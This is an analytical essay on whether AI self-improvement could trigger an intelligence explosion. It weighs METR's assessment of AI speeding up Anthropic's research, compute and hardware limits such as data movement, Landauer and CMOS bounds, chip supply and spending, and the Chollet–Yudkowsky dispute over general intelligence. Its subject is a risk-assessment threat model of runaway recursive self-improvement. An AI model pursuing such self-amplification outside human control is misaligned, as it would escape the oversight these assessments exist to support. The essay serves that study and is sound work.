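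The difference matters because Anthropic ties its safety commitments to such thresholds. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### Why a doubled pace is not yet a self-sustaining loop

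METR found that AI now helps AI research a lot, but it measured the pace of a company whose training compute was still growing. A self-sustaining loop has to keep accelerating without growth in outside inputs. To tell whether the loop sustains itself, one would need to know how fast AI's help grows as the models improve.

A single doubling in the pace of AI research doesn't show whether the pace will level off or keep accelerating. Suppose AI has doubled the pace this year. If models raise it to 2.3 times the original pace next year and 2.4 times the year after, the doubling was close to a one-time gain. If they raise it to 4 times and then 8 times, the feedback loop is producing runaway growth.

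METR looked for things that might stop the acceleration and saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks in algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments or data over the next 12 months. This finding counts against the expectation that progress will stall within a year, but METR has little confidence in it because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. Anthropic also redacted the analysis behind the finding.

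The finding about training compute means that compute did not grow *faster* than before, though it may have grown very fast throughout. Suppose that growth in training compute supplied half of Anthropic's progress before October 2025, and that compute has kept growing at the same rate. If the earlier pace of progress is 1, compute growth still contributes 0.5, so the contribution from everything else must have risen from 0.5 to 1.4 to bring the total to 1.9. On these made-up but reasonable numbers, the part of progress that does not come from training compute has sped up 2.8-fold, compared with 1.9-fold for progress overall. But if training compute stopped growing tomorrow, the pace would immediately drop from 1.9 to 1.4.

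It might then drop further. AI agents and the experiments they design both run on chips, so a company can speed up its research by buying more chips for both while its training runs grow at the usual rate. METR's finding therefore counts against the idea that AI progress simply follows training compute. It does not show how long progress would last on a fixed stock of chips, which is what the hardware-limits view and the explosion view disagree about.

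### How much of the work does AI do?

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, released in September 2026, sorts the company's AI research work by how large a role Claude plays in it. The share that Claude "leads", with people supervising, rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. These ratings call for caution because Anthropic's own models made them, and a model may not apply the label "leads" as a person would. Naam points out that in the same data Claude collaborates on or leads more than 90% of the work but completes none of it autonomously.

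The share of research work Claude does is a poor measure of how much it speeds up research. If Claude did its 26% instantly and nothing else changed, the remaining 74% would take as long as before, and research would go about 1.35 times as fast. The index can therefore rise steeply with only a modest increase in speed. It also doesn't count the hours Claude may save researchers on projects they lead.

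Anthropic's staff report much larger effects. In informal Slack polls in October, users of the company's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, double what they had said about Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats this as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. In May, METR had also criticised an Anthropic staff survey for its sample size, coarse questions and framing.

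The gap between 12 and 2 could arise because compute limits research or because people overestimate their own productivity. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 and a fixed stock of chips, 12 times the labour would yield only 1.8 times the output, which is close to what METR found. But in a survey that METR published in May 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, and put the increase in the *value* of the work at only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. METR expects reported gains in speed to be larger than the gains in value.

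The amount of code engineers ship can be measured without relying on their impressions of how much AI helps. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported in June 2026 that its engineers ship eight times as much code as they did from 2021 to 2025. Since coding is only part of research, this does not mean eight times the research. To estimate the gain in research, Thomas Kwa of METR (2026) assumed that the new code is as good and as concise as the old and applied several standard economic models. All of them implied a gain of more than twofold per researcher from coding agents alone. For example, if coding makes up a third of research and the elasticity of substitution is 1, eight times the code yields 8^(1/3), or twice, the research. The result depends heavily on the assumption about code quality, because AI can easily produce long-winded code. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion.

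### Can agents do the research itself?

All these measures concern help with work that people direct. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to the explosion view's premise. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 two research questions from work for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The questions were unpublished, so the agents could not look up the answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had done the original work rejected both results. A further run on one of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome.

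Two cases are a small sample, and people who have spent months on a question may judge someone else's answer harshly. Anthropic has also trained stronger models since. Still, the result fits METR's finding of a doubled pace on well-specified tasks. Agents have become good at the well-specified part of research, such as writing code and running experiments. If choosing what to investigate and recognising a good result remain hard for AI, the acceleration may be a growth spurt of the kind Cunningham and colleagues describe.

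Another approach is to look at what the research produces. Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush searched public records of discoveries and published the results through METR in August 2026. The great advantage of these records is that companies cannot redact them. But they are slow to reflect changes inside a company, and companies keep their best training methods secret, so the discoveries that matter most for self-improvement are the least likely to appear.

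### Naam's estimate of the missing strength

In a guest post for Noahpinion in September 2026, Naam argued that the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, and stronger still to run away. A loop that just sustains itself returns a further 1% for every 1% by which AI improves. On Naam's estimate, today's loop returns only 0.1 to 0.2%. Each further improvement is smaller than the last, so an initial improvement of 1% grows to a total of between 1.11 and 1.25%. The loop would then add only about a tenth to a quarter to the progress that people and chips produce.

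Naam supports his scepticism with data from OpenAI on its own research tasks, which he compares with METR's time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes at a given success rate. METR put the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at three hours on its own coding tasks. Inside OpenAI, the tasks that models completed 80% of the time without human help were only about 15 minutes long, and the July 2026 results were close to the average for the year so far. Naam concedes that the two sets of tasks differ, but the comparison is still a good reason not to treat a benchmark horizon as the length of time an AI researcher can be left to work alone. It is weaker evidence that research ability has stood still, because staff may hand over vaguer and harder tasks as the models improve, which would hold the success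 rate down.

The multiple depends mainly on the assumption that the loop's present strength is a fair guide to its strength later, when AI does more of the work. Naam expects AI to become more autonomous but still face diminishing returns, and doubts that a runaway loop is possible without a major conceptual breakthrough. Cunningham and colleagues, by contrast, expect each gain in capability to help research more than the last.

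METR's later figure does not overturn the estimate. As a rough check, if the 1.6-fold boost from AI worked out above arrived over the 16 ECI points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, that is about 3% a point. Cunningham and colleagues calculated that a self-sustaining loop needs 15% a point, so the loop would have to be five times stronger, which is the lower end of Naam's range. The true shortfall may well be smaller, because the check leaves out the help that AI gave before October 2025, and because going 1.6 times as fast takes more than 1.6 times the effort when the remaining improvements are harder to find.

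METR's figure casts doubt on the assumption that the strength of the feedback loop is constant. If AI added little to the pace of AI research in early 2025 and now increases it by more than half, the loop has probably strengthened. A second assessment of the same kind in 2027 would be more useful than any refinement of the current estimate, because it could show whether AI's contribution had grown again.

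### Linear or exponential?

AI progress looks linear on one common measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and exponential on another, METR's time horizon. Naam cites Epoch AI's rule of thumb that a gain of five ECI points corresponds to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. The table follows a hypothetical series of models that starts with a two-hour horizon and gains 15 ECI points a year, about the recent rate at the frontier.

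| | ECI points gained since the start | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 2 hours |
| After 1 year | 15 | 16 hours |
| After 2 years | 30 | 128 hours (about three working weeks) |
| After 3 years | 45 | 1,024 hours (about six working months) |

The two columns describe the same progress. The ECI works like a logarithmic scale, much as Elo does for chess, so multiplying the hours by a given factor always adds the same number of points. Saying "AI progress is linear" means little without naming a unit. Progress can be linear on the ECI while AI goes from tasks that take an afternoon to tasks that take half a year within three years.

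Steadily growing spending on chips and researchers can make time horizons grow exponentially without any feedback from AI, so exponential growth is not evidence of an intelligence explosion either. A doubling time that keeps shrinking would be a sign of one. On the ECI, the line would keep bending upwards, which is why METR's ratio of slopes is interesting. If the ECI gain went from 15 points a year to 1.9 times that, the time horizon would grow about 50-fold a year instead of 8-fold.

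The public record does not yet show such a bend. On Epoch AI's index, the best score was 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The last increase is about 16 points a year, barely above the 14 or 15 that Epoch AI gives as the trend since 2024. Either Anthropic has sped up and the rest of the industry has not, or the acceleration is mostly in models that companies have yet to release, or METR's ratio is too high. Anthropic's internal scores are not directly comparable with the public ones, so plotting them together would not show which explanation is right.

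A combined trend can also accelerate just because the mix of companies changes. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives the example of revenue. The combined revenue of frontier AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026. But OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic 10-fold, so combined growth speeds up as Anthropic's share of the total rises, even if neither company grows any faster than before.

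Time horizons did grow faster, at least until early 2026. METR originally estimated that they doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. After METR revised its tasks in January 2026, the forum post *METR Time Horizons* put the rate at 10-fold a year. The post predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, because companies had been rapidly expanding reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) from a small base, and could not keep doing so once it took up a sizable part of their compute.

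It is hard to say whether that has happened, because the test no longer measures the best models reliably. METR's latest 50% horizons are about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and "at least 16 hours" for Claude Mythos Preview, and it considers anything above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Of the 170 tasks in the suite that Transformer's *Against the METR graph* examined, 66 take a person 30 seconds or less, only seven are complex research tasks of at least eight hours, and nearly all the rest take between a minute and five hours. About a third of the tasks in the collection that supplied most of the suite have public solutions, which models may have seen in training. Understanding AI noted that when Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, it became difficult to put an upper bound on the model's ability, so the apparent acceleration of those months might have been a statistical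 artefact.

The ECI has a milder form of the same problem. Most of its benchmarks are now too easy for a model like Mythos Preview, which makes the top scores less certain. METR's headline, which equates one year's progress with that of the previous two, also assumes that a point near the top of the scale represents as much progress as a point lower down, but the top is where the scale has the fewest difficult tasks to calibrate it.

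## How close is computing hardware to its limits?

METR measured the speed-up at a company whose computing power was growing throughout. Dettmers thinks that kind of growth is about to end. If he is right, AI that improves itself will have to do so on roughly the chips that exist in 2027, and an intelligence explosion would have to come from better software alone.

### The argument from data movement

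Dettmers builds his case in five steps:

1. A chip does useful work only if it brings distant pieces of data together and combines them, so it has to move data as well as transform it.
2. Smaller transistors make arithmetic much cheaper but help less with movement. Memory now takes up almost all the area of a chip, and a designer could easily add far more arithmetic units than the memory could feed.
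3. GPUs reached their best performance per dollar around 2018. Later gains came from features that a manufacturer can add only once, such as shorter numbers (16 bits, then 8, then 4), tensor cores (circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers) and high-bandwidth memory, or HBM, which stacks memory chips beside the processor.
4. Those features are nearly used up, and better design of whole racks and data centres will run out in 2026 or 2027.
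5. Better GPUs used to supply the exponentially growing compute that AI progress needs, at a roughly steady cost. Now the cost itself must grow exponentially, which soon becomes infeasible.

The first two steps are well supported. Dettmers illustrates them with caches, the small memories on a chip that keep data near the arithmetic units. A chip's three levels of cache use the same technology, but the larger ones are slower because the data have further to travel.

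His claim that data movement scales with the square of distance is too strong. The delay along a plain wire does scale this way, because resistance and capacitance both grow with length and the delay depends on their product. But engineers put amplifiers along long wires, which makes the delay roughly proportional to length. The energy needed to send a bit is proportional to length with or without amplifiers. Distance also grows more slowly than memory capacity, since a flat memory with four times the capacity is only twice as wide.

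Memory has improved more slowly than arithmetic in AI chips. Longterm Wiki's *Trends in Machine Learning Hardware*, which summarises an Epoch AI study of chips from 2010 to 2023, reports that computing performance doubled every 2.3 years, while memory capacity and bandwidth doubled about every four. Over 13 years, those rates give about a 50-fold increase in computing performance and a 10-fold increase in memory capacity and bandwidth. For later chips, Wing's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, an investor's analysis, reports that low-precision arithmetic performance increased at least 56-fold from Nvidia's A100 to its Rubin generation, while memory bandwidth increased 11-fold. Part of the 56-fold increase comes from using shorter numbers, which also leave fewer bits to move, so the true gap is smaller than it looks.

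The imbalance matters most when a language model writes its answer. For each token (a word or piece of a word), the chip must read all the model's active weights from memory, but it does little computation with them. According to Wing, a chip serving few users at a time performs one or two operations per byte, though its designers built it for two or three hundred. Serving many users together helps because the chip can use each weight many times per read.

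### Have GPUs stopped improving?

Current data contradict the third step. Epoch AI found that the computing performance the average dollar bought, adjusted for inflation, grew 49% a year from 2023 to 2025 (90% confidence interval 36 to 66%). It measured performance as operations per second multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits. A chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long scores no better on this measure, so the use of shorter numbers, the main one-off feature on Dettmers's list, cannot account for the growth.

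Performance per dollar has also risen over longer periods. Nvidia's GB300, a 2025 chip, costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 and performs about 200 times as well, which makes it 37 times as cost-effective. Tensor cores, which the P100 lacked, explain some of that gain. But the A100 of 2020 had them, and the GB300 still gives more than three and a half times as much performance per dollar. That is an improvement of nearly 30% a year, all of it after the supposed peak.

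The 49% may not be a reliable guide to future growth. It is based on 12 quarters, and most of the growth came when buyers switched to a single new generation of chips, Nvidia's Blackwell. Until mid-2024, performance per dollar had risen by only 6% a year. Epoch AI also priced Google's and Amazon's chips at what the companies paid to have them made, which makes them look cheaper relative to Nvidia's.

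Dettmers could object that these figures all describe peak performance, taken from specification sheets, and that memory cannot keep up with it. Epoch AI has since built an index that also accounts for memory and communication between chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that, by this measure, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while plain computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The newer hardware could therefore run about 1.8 times as much agent work per unit of arithmetic. This is the opposite of what Dettmers predicts, although one year of data does not establish a trend.

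Dettmers's argument about the one-off features is stronger. According to Epoch AI, the raw number of operations per second that a GPU can do has grown by about 20% a year, and tensor cores and shorter numbers added further gains. Once numbers are down to 4 bits, they can be halved only twice more, to 2 bits and then 1, and Dettmers's own research on number formats suggests that going below 4 bits already loses about as much as it gains. If nothing replaces these features, a reasonable guess is that hardware improvement will slow towards 20% a year, a doubling every four years, which would be a serious slowdown but far from a halt.

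The history in his fifth step is also inaccurate. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), an Epoch AI study of more than 500 machines, attributes the growth in training compute mainly to larger supercomputers rather than better chips. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while the cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year. The amount of training compute a dollar buys has therefore grown only about 1.4-fold a year. AI companies have been paying exponentially growing bills for years, so the exponential cost is not a new obstacle. It is fair to ask how long they can keep paying, but that question is separate from whether chips are still improving.

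### Fu's reply

Dan Fu, who leads the kernel team at the computing company Together AI (kernels are the small programs that run directly on a GPU), answered Dettmers within a week. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarizes his argument that developers waste most of their hardware's capacity. Large training runs, such as those for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4, often use only about 20% of the arithmetic their chips could do, and running a finished model often uses less than 10%. He adds that the models people were judging in late 2025 were trained on old hardware, and that clusters of more than 100,000 of the latest GPUs had yet to affect the results.

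The training figure does leave room for improvement. Some well-tuned runs already reach 35 to 40%, so 60% is ambitious but conceivable, and going from 20 to 60% would triple the useful compute. The gain Fu identifies is fairly large, but a company can make it only once, like the others Dettmers describes. With training compute growing fivefold a year, a tripling equals about eight months of growth.

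Low utilisation when running models is weaker evidence, because data movement causes much of it. Arithmetic units count as unused while they wait for memory, and better software can eliminate only some of that waiting.

Fu's point about old hardware is that if released models were trained on chips bought one or two years earlier, a plateau in late 2025 would be weak evidence of what the newest machines can do. Those machines have kept growing. By November 2026, Epoch AI put the largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, at the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, Nvidia's main AI chips of 2023.

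### The thermodynamic limit

Computing hardware is limited by what physics allows, what engineers can build, and what companies can buy. People in this debate mix these limits together, but the physical limit is the furthest away.

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least

k_B × T × ln 2

of heat, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvins. At room temperature this is 1.38 × 10^-23 × 300 × 0.693, or about 2.87 × 10^-21 joules, the value that *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II* (2026) also gives.

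An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, according to the chip analysts at SemiAnalysis, and draws about 700 watts. Each operation therefore uses about 7 × 10^-13 joules, or 250 million times Landauer's minimum for erasing one bit. This ratio overstates the gap, because ordinary logic gates discard information at every step and a single multiplication erases many bits. If it erases 1,000 bits, to pick a number for illustration, the chip still uses 250,000 times the minimum energy.

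Most of that gap is out of reach. A computer reaches Landauer's minimum only if it stays in equilibrium throughout, as *Energy-Time-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Thermodynamic Computing* (2026) points out, and that means computing infinitely slowly. Any computation that finishes uses more energy, and a faster or more reliable one uses more still. The bound also doesn't account for how transistors work. Every time a gate switches, it charges or discharges a small capacitance at the supply voltage, and *The World Model Planning Accelerator (WMPA)* (2026) treats the energy this takes as the more realistic minimum. The wires between gates use energy too. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) calls limits on Landauer's scale "conceptual yardsticks far beyond current hardware".

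The limit for CMOS, the transistor technology in nearly all of today's chips, is a more useful ceiling. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates it in two ways, from the energy lost in wiring and from all the main energy costs in a chip designed purely for efficiency. The combined estimate is 4.7 × 10^15 four-bit operations per joule, about 200 times as efficient as the processors of the time. At that ceiling, each operation would still use about 74,000 times Landauer's minimum for erasing one bit.

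CMOS can therefore close a factor of about 200 in a gap of hundreds of millions. Dettmers gave a similar estimate in an old forum comment, posted as tim_dettmers while he was a doctoral student. He considered two orders of magnitude of further improvement realistic and anything beyond that "wishful thinking". He also expected the industry to hit the physical boundaries within a couple of years, which is harder to reconcile with the data. At the pace given in Rahman (2024), *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*, a 200-fold gain would take about 16 years, so chips would reach the ceiling around 2039. Ho and colleagues aim only to be right within an order of magnitude. If the true factor is 20, the date is about 2032, and if it is 2,000, about 2046.

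Other technologies might use far less energy than digital chips. *Training thermodynamic computers by gradient descent* (2025) describes a device that would compute with random thermal motion instead of suppressing it, and estimates that it could recognise handwritten digits using less than a ten-millionth of the energy a digital chip needs. However, nobody has built the device, and recognising digits is very easy by current standards.

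### The argument from brains

Dettmers uses biology to support his argument that computing has physical limits. He says that food supply limits how much an animal can compute, and that one can calculate a primate's number of neurons from its average calorie intake with 99% accuracy. In his account, cooking raised the limit for humans by making more calories available, and the energy needed for pregnancy sets the current limit. He concludes that human intelligence has reached a physical limit and that digital computers are close to theirs.

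He cites no study for the 99% or for the claim about pregnancy. Pregnancy is doubtful as a limit on adult brains, because a newborn's brain is less than a third of its adult size, and other people can help feed the child after birth. His example of cooking also weakens his argument, because if a change in technology raised the limit once, the limit came from how people got their energy and not from intelligence itself.

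Even if both claims are true, neither limits a data centre. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, while today's largest data centres approach a gigawatt, enough to power 50 million brains.

A better reply for Dettmers would be that silicon uses energy far less efficiently than the brain. In his old comment, he put the brain's density of computation many orders of magnitude above that of any classical computer we could ever design. Davidson and Houlden estimate that a human lifetime of learning takes about 10^24 operations. Spread over 30 years, that is roughly 10^15 operations per second, about what one H100 can do. The H100 uses 35 times as much power as the brain, so on this estimate the brain is far more efficient. But Colossus 2 would still match the raw computation of 1.5 million brains, or 1,500 if Davidson and Houlden have underestimated the brain a thousandfold.

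A shortage of energy would not stop such a machine from thinking as well as a person, but this does not mean that anyone knows how to program it to do so.

### Memory, packaging and networks

Engineering limits are closer, and they partly reflect the difficulty of moving data. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging, the process that joins processors and memory into one unit, limited AI chip production in 2025, while the supply of processors did not. Dettmers expects memory and packaging to keep improving for a while, but regards these as the last improvements left.

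Raising the speed for a single user is harder than raising total output. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* calculates that the memory bandwidth of Nvidia's B200 should let it generate up to 3,047 tokens per second for one user. In practice, GPUs are far slower than this. Bandwidth has risen two- to threefold with each generation, but latency, the wait before the first data arrive, has not improved. At very high speeds, the chip also loses much of its time starting and stopping kernels.

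This matters for the explosion view because companies can buy more chips to run more copies of a model, but more chips don't make any one copy think faster. The speed-up that Davidson and Houlden calculate for software research comes mostly from faster thinking, and if latency prevents that, extra copies are a poor substitute. But some of the delay comes from software, and programmers are already finding ways to avoid the repeated starts and stops.

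Dettmers has also long worried about networks. In the same comment, he argued that because light has a fixed speed and "networking scales abysmally", a cluster has a maximum size beyond which adding chips makes it slower. Such a maximum may exist for any given way of training, but companies have still built much larger clusters. The biggest supercomputers had just passed 100,000 chips in early 2025. One training run may not be able to use all of a data centre equivalent to 1.5 million H100s efficiently, and much of the capacity may go to serving customers or to many smaller experiments.

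### Power, chips and money

Buyers could run into supply limits even if engineers kept improving the hardware. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after a surge of about sixfold in 2023. Training compute for the leading models has grown fivefold a year. These two rates can't both continue for long, because the largest training run's share of the world's chips would double every year. If it used 3% of them today, it would need nearly all of them in five years. Growth in training compute must therefore slow towards the growth of the total, whether or not GPUs keep improving.

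Total computing power is growing more because of increased spending than because of better technology. If each dollar buys 49% more performance each year and computing power grows 2.5-fold, spending must grow about 1.7-fold. Epoch AI's sales data fit this fairly well. Buyers of the main AI chips spent about $16 billion in the last quarter of 2023, $39 billion a year later and $60 billion at the end of 2025. So if chips had stopped improving, as Dettmers says they have, the computing power sold each quarter would still have grown by more than half over 2025.

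Spending can't keep growing at that rate for long either. Five more years of 1.7-fold annual growth would bring it to more than $3 trillion a year, close to 3% of current world output, excluding buildings and electricity. AI may bring in enough money to justify this. If it doesn't, the economic half of Dettmers's argument will turn out to be right, though for reasons largely unrelated to caches.

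In the near term, power and construction look less restrictive than one might expect. Epoch AI finds that companies can build a gigawatt-scale data centre in about two years. SemiAnalysis reported in October 2026 that 60 gigawatts of data centres were under construction and forecast that 50 gigawatts would open in 2027. It was less sure of its forecast for 2028, and called a prolonged freeze on permits in Texas the biggest single risk to construction in the United States. Such a freeze is a political limit, which legislators can remove faster than engineers can make transistors smaller.

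Chip factories respond more slowly. *Thoughts on the AI buildout* notes that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, had invested about $150 billion over five years, and that Nvidia's 2025 earnings alone could cover the last three years of that spending. The AI industry could evidently pay for more factories, but someone has to risk the money before the demand is certain and then wait for the factories to open.

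### How long would a hundredfold increase take?

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) combines hardware and software in one model. It first lets software improve as fast as research allows, then compares the compute needed to run the resulting AI with the compute that exists. In this model, hardware can therefore delay an advance without affecting whether self-improvement becomes self-sustaining.

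For illustration, he assumes that superintelligence needs 100 times the compute of AGI, and that capacity grows at a continuous rate of 0.25 a year, or about 28% annually. A hundredfold increase then takes

ln 100 ÷ 0.25 = 4.6 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 18 years.

If capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, as sales now do, it takes

ln 100 ÷ ln 2.5 = 4.6 ÷ 0.92 ≈ 5 years.

The 100 and the 0.25 are assumptions, and Burtsev does not present them as estimates. The wait also depends on what he calls headroom, the ratio of available compute to the compute AGI needs, measured when software reaches the level of AGI. With a headroom of 8, the world has eight times the compute that AGI needs, and with 0.75 it has too little even for AGI. The table applies his assumptions to both growth rates.

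| Headroom when the software reaches AGI | Wait for enough compute, at 28% a year | Wait at 2.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10 years | 2.8 years |
| 2 | 16 years | 4.3 years |
| 1 | 18 years | 5.0 years |
| 0.75 | 20 years | 5.3 years |

Hardware is a bottleneck if these waits are longer than the time the software needs. In Burtsev's scenario where self-improvement is only just self-amplifying, software takes about 12 years to go from AGI to superintelligence. At 2.5-fold growth, the hardware would be ready long before then. In his fastest scenario, the software takes less than six months, and even the shortest wait in the table is several times longer. Hardware therefore most slows the explosions that would otherwise be fastest, stretching them from months to years.

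Nvidia's leading chips have improved per dollar by about 28% a year since 2020, so compute would grow at about that rate if buyers stopped increasing their budgets. The 2.5-fold rate requires buyers to keep increasing their budgets by about two thirds every year. All these waits shrink if AI finds ways to run a superintelligence on less than 100 times the compute. How far software research can do that with few experiments depends on how well thinking substitutes for compute.

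### Can AI speed up the hardware?

Good expected machines to design better machines, but Dettmers thinks even a superintelligence could not speed up the development, manufacture or testing of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). He also thinks it would find little to improve in neural network designs or the systems that run them, because both are close to physically optimal.

The best evidence so far is for software that gets more out of existing chips. In a discussion with Dettmers on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling* (2026), Fu said that AI agents can now write GPU kernels, which he called "final boss" work. His company had been more cautious in its summary a month earlier, which mentioned human guidance. Dettmers told listeners to use agents or be left behind. This is consistent with his essay, since he thinks AI is useful and objects only to the idea of runaway self-improvement.

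In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that made one important kernel 23% faster, which shortened the training of Google's Gemini models by 1%. Speeding up one kernel usually shortens training by much less than the kernel's own speedup, because each kernel is a small part of the whole computation. AlphaEvolve also proposed a simpler version of an arithmetic circuit, which Google adopted for a future chip. AI has therefore already contributed to the design of hardware that will run AI, though this contribution was to one circuit rather than a whole chip.

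Manufacturing limits how much AI could speed up hardware progress by designing chips faster. Suppose a new chip takes 18 months to design and another 18 to test, produce and install. AI that designs ten times as fast would cut the cycle from 36 months to about 20. If each generation still brought the same gain, performance per dollar would double every year instead of rising by 49%. That would be a large change, and Dettmers gives no good reason to rule it out before 2039 or so, when CMOS may reach its ceiling. But further progress in design would then save at most another two months, because testing, production and installation would still take 18. To shorten that stage, AI would have to improve the way people or robots make things. The shortages of HBM and packaging in 2025 occurred in that stage.

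## Is there such a thing as general intelligence?

More computing power makes AI more capable than people only if it makes AI better at many kinds of problems. In his 2017 essay, Chollet argued that nothing can be better at solving problems in general. He compared improving a brain alone to speeding up a factory's conveyor belt, which does not raise output. He supported his view with a theorem and several examples from animals and people, and Yudkowsky answered each in MIRI's reply.

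### The no-free-lunch theorem

Chollet's mathematical argument uses the "no free lunch" theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. In Chollet's summary, no problem-solving algorithm can beat random chance across all possible problems, so an algorithm can be good only at some set of problems. He concluded that general intelligence does not exist and that human intelligence is specialised for being human, just as an octopus's is for being an octopus.

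Coin flips show why the theorem is true. Three flips have eight possible outcomes, and two of them, HHH and HHT, begin with two heads. After two heads, a learner that predicts a third is right in one case and wrong in the other, and so is a learner that predicts tails. If every sequence is equally likely, tails is as likely as heads even after a thousand heads in a row. Nobody can learn from experience in such a world, so every method of prediction does equally well.

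The computer scientist Scott Aaronson was annoyed to see Chollet cite the no free lunch theorem, since it shows only the trivial fact that nothing beats brute-force search on *random* problems. Problems in the real world have patterns. For example, a coin that has landed heads a thousand times will almost certainly land heads again, because it is probably a trick coin.

Yudkowsky used coins to explain what "more general" can mean in a world with regularities. He compared several ways of predicting the next flip:

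- A fixed rule always gives heads a probability of 0.73.
- Laplace's rule of succession estimates the coin's bias from past flips. After M heads and N tails, it gives heads a probability of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2). It starts at ½, and after four heads and no tails it gives tails a probability of 1/6.
- A pattern-spotter, such as a person, also notices regularities in the order of the flips, like strict alternation.

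The table shows the probability of heads that each would settle on after many flips.

| What the coin does | Fixed rule | Laplace's rule | Pattern-spotter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lands heads 73% of the time | 73% | about 73% | about 73% |
| Lands heads 7% of the time | 73% | about 7% | about 7% |
| Alternates: heads, tails, heads, tails | 73% | about 50% | near 100% and near 0% in turn |
| Lands heads half the time, with no pattern | 73% | about 50% | about 50% |

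The fixed rule works for only one biased coin, Laplace's rule works for all of them, and the pattern-spotter also handles the alternating coin. This extra breadth sacrifices little accuracy. If the coin lands heads 73% of the time, Laplace's rule gives 10/14, or 71%, after nine heads in 12 flips. After 146 heads in 200 flips, it gives 147/202, or 73%. From then on, the fixed rule has almost no advantage, even on the coin that suits it best.

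None of these learners beats chance when averaged over all possible sequences, as Chollet's theorem requires. But almost all of those sequences are patternless noise, which nobody needs an AI to predict. The theorem rules out a learner that succeeds everywhere, which few people believed in, but it allows one that succeeds at far more real problems than a human does. Yudkowsky's example of a difference in generality is that people have walked on the Moon and octopuses have not. The Moon has no air, but the laws of physics are the same there, so what people had learned on Earth still worked.

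### What learning costs

The coin example shows that one learner can be more general than another, but a more general learner can need far more data. Laplace's rule has only one number to learn. A learner that keeps a separate estimate for each possible sequence of the last ten flips can pick up any pattern that depends on those ten, but it has 2^10, or 1,024, numbers to learn. At 200 flips for each, it needs about 200,000 flips. If it uses the last 20 flips instead, it needs about 200 million.

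A learner can avoid most of this burden by starting with good assumptions about which patterns to expect. Choosing those assumptions is a kind of specialisation, which gives Chollet's argument some support. Solomonoff induction is at the other extreme. This theoretical method considers every pattern a computer program could produce and favours those with the shortest programs. It is more general than any human and would learn from very little data, but no real computer could run it.

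Yudkowsky's main practical example was AlphaGo Zero, a Google DeepMind program that taught itself to play Go far better than any human in three days, without studying human games. DeepMind reported that the program played 4.9 million games against itself in that time. A person who played ten games a day would need more than 1,300 years to play that many. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota needed 45,000 years of game time, a figure that *Notes on 'On the Measure of Intelligence'* (2022) cites as an example of how inefficiently such systems learn. Both programs could get this much practice because a computer can play games very fast, but a system that had to learn by running a company or a chemistry laboratory could not.

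Chollet showed that a learner needs some experience, and Yudkowsky correctly replied that it may not need much. He suggested that an AI might master an octopus's body in three days, when a critic might expect three decades. But neither of them estimated how much experience an AI would need for problems like AI research. The coin example doesn't settle that question, which matters more to the pace of self-improvement than the theorem does.

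### Octopuses, feral children and high IQs

Chollet imagined putting a newborn human brain into an octopus at the bottom of the sea, and doubted that it would survive for more than a few days. A human brain has built-in expectations of hands that grab, a mouth that sucks and eyes in a head that moves, and he thought it could not take control of a body that lacked these features.

Yudkowsky replied that the part of the brain that controls movement could be like the fixed rule, unable to learn anything else, or like Laplace's rule with a head start. Suppose a learner begins as if it had already seen 72 heads and 26 tails. Its first prediction is 73/100, the same as the fixed rule's. If the coin lands heads 7% of the time, the learner will still predict 13% after a thousand flips, while a learner with no head start would predict 7%. Wrong initial expectations slow learning but do not prevent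 it. He added that people learn to drive cars and fly aircraft, which their evolutionary ancestors never did, and that with a console or some machine-learning software they could probably learn to control eight arms.

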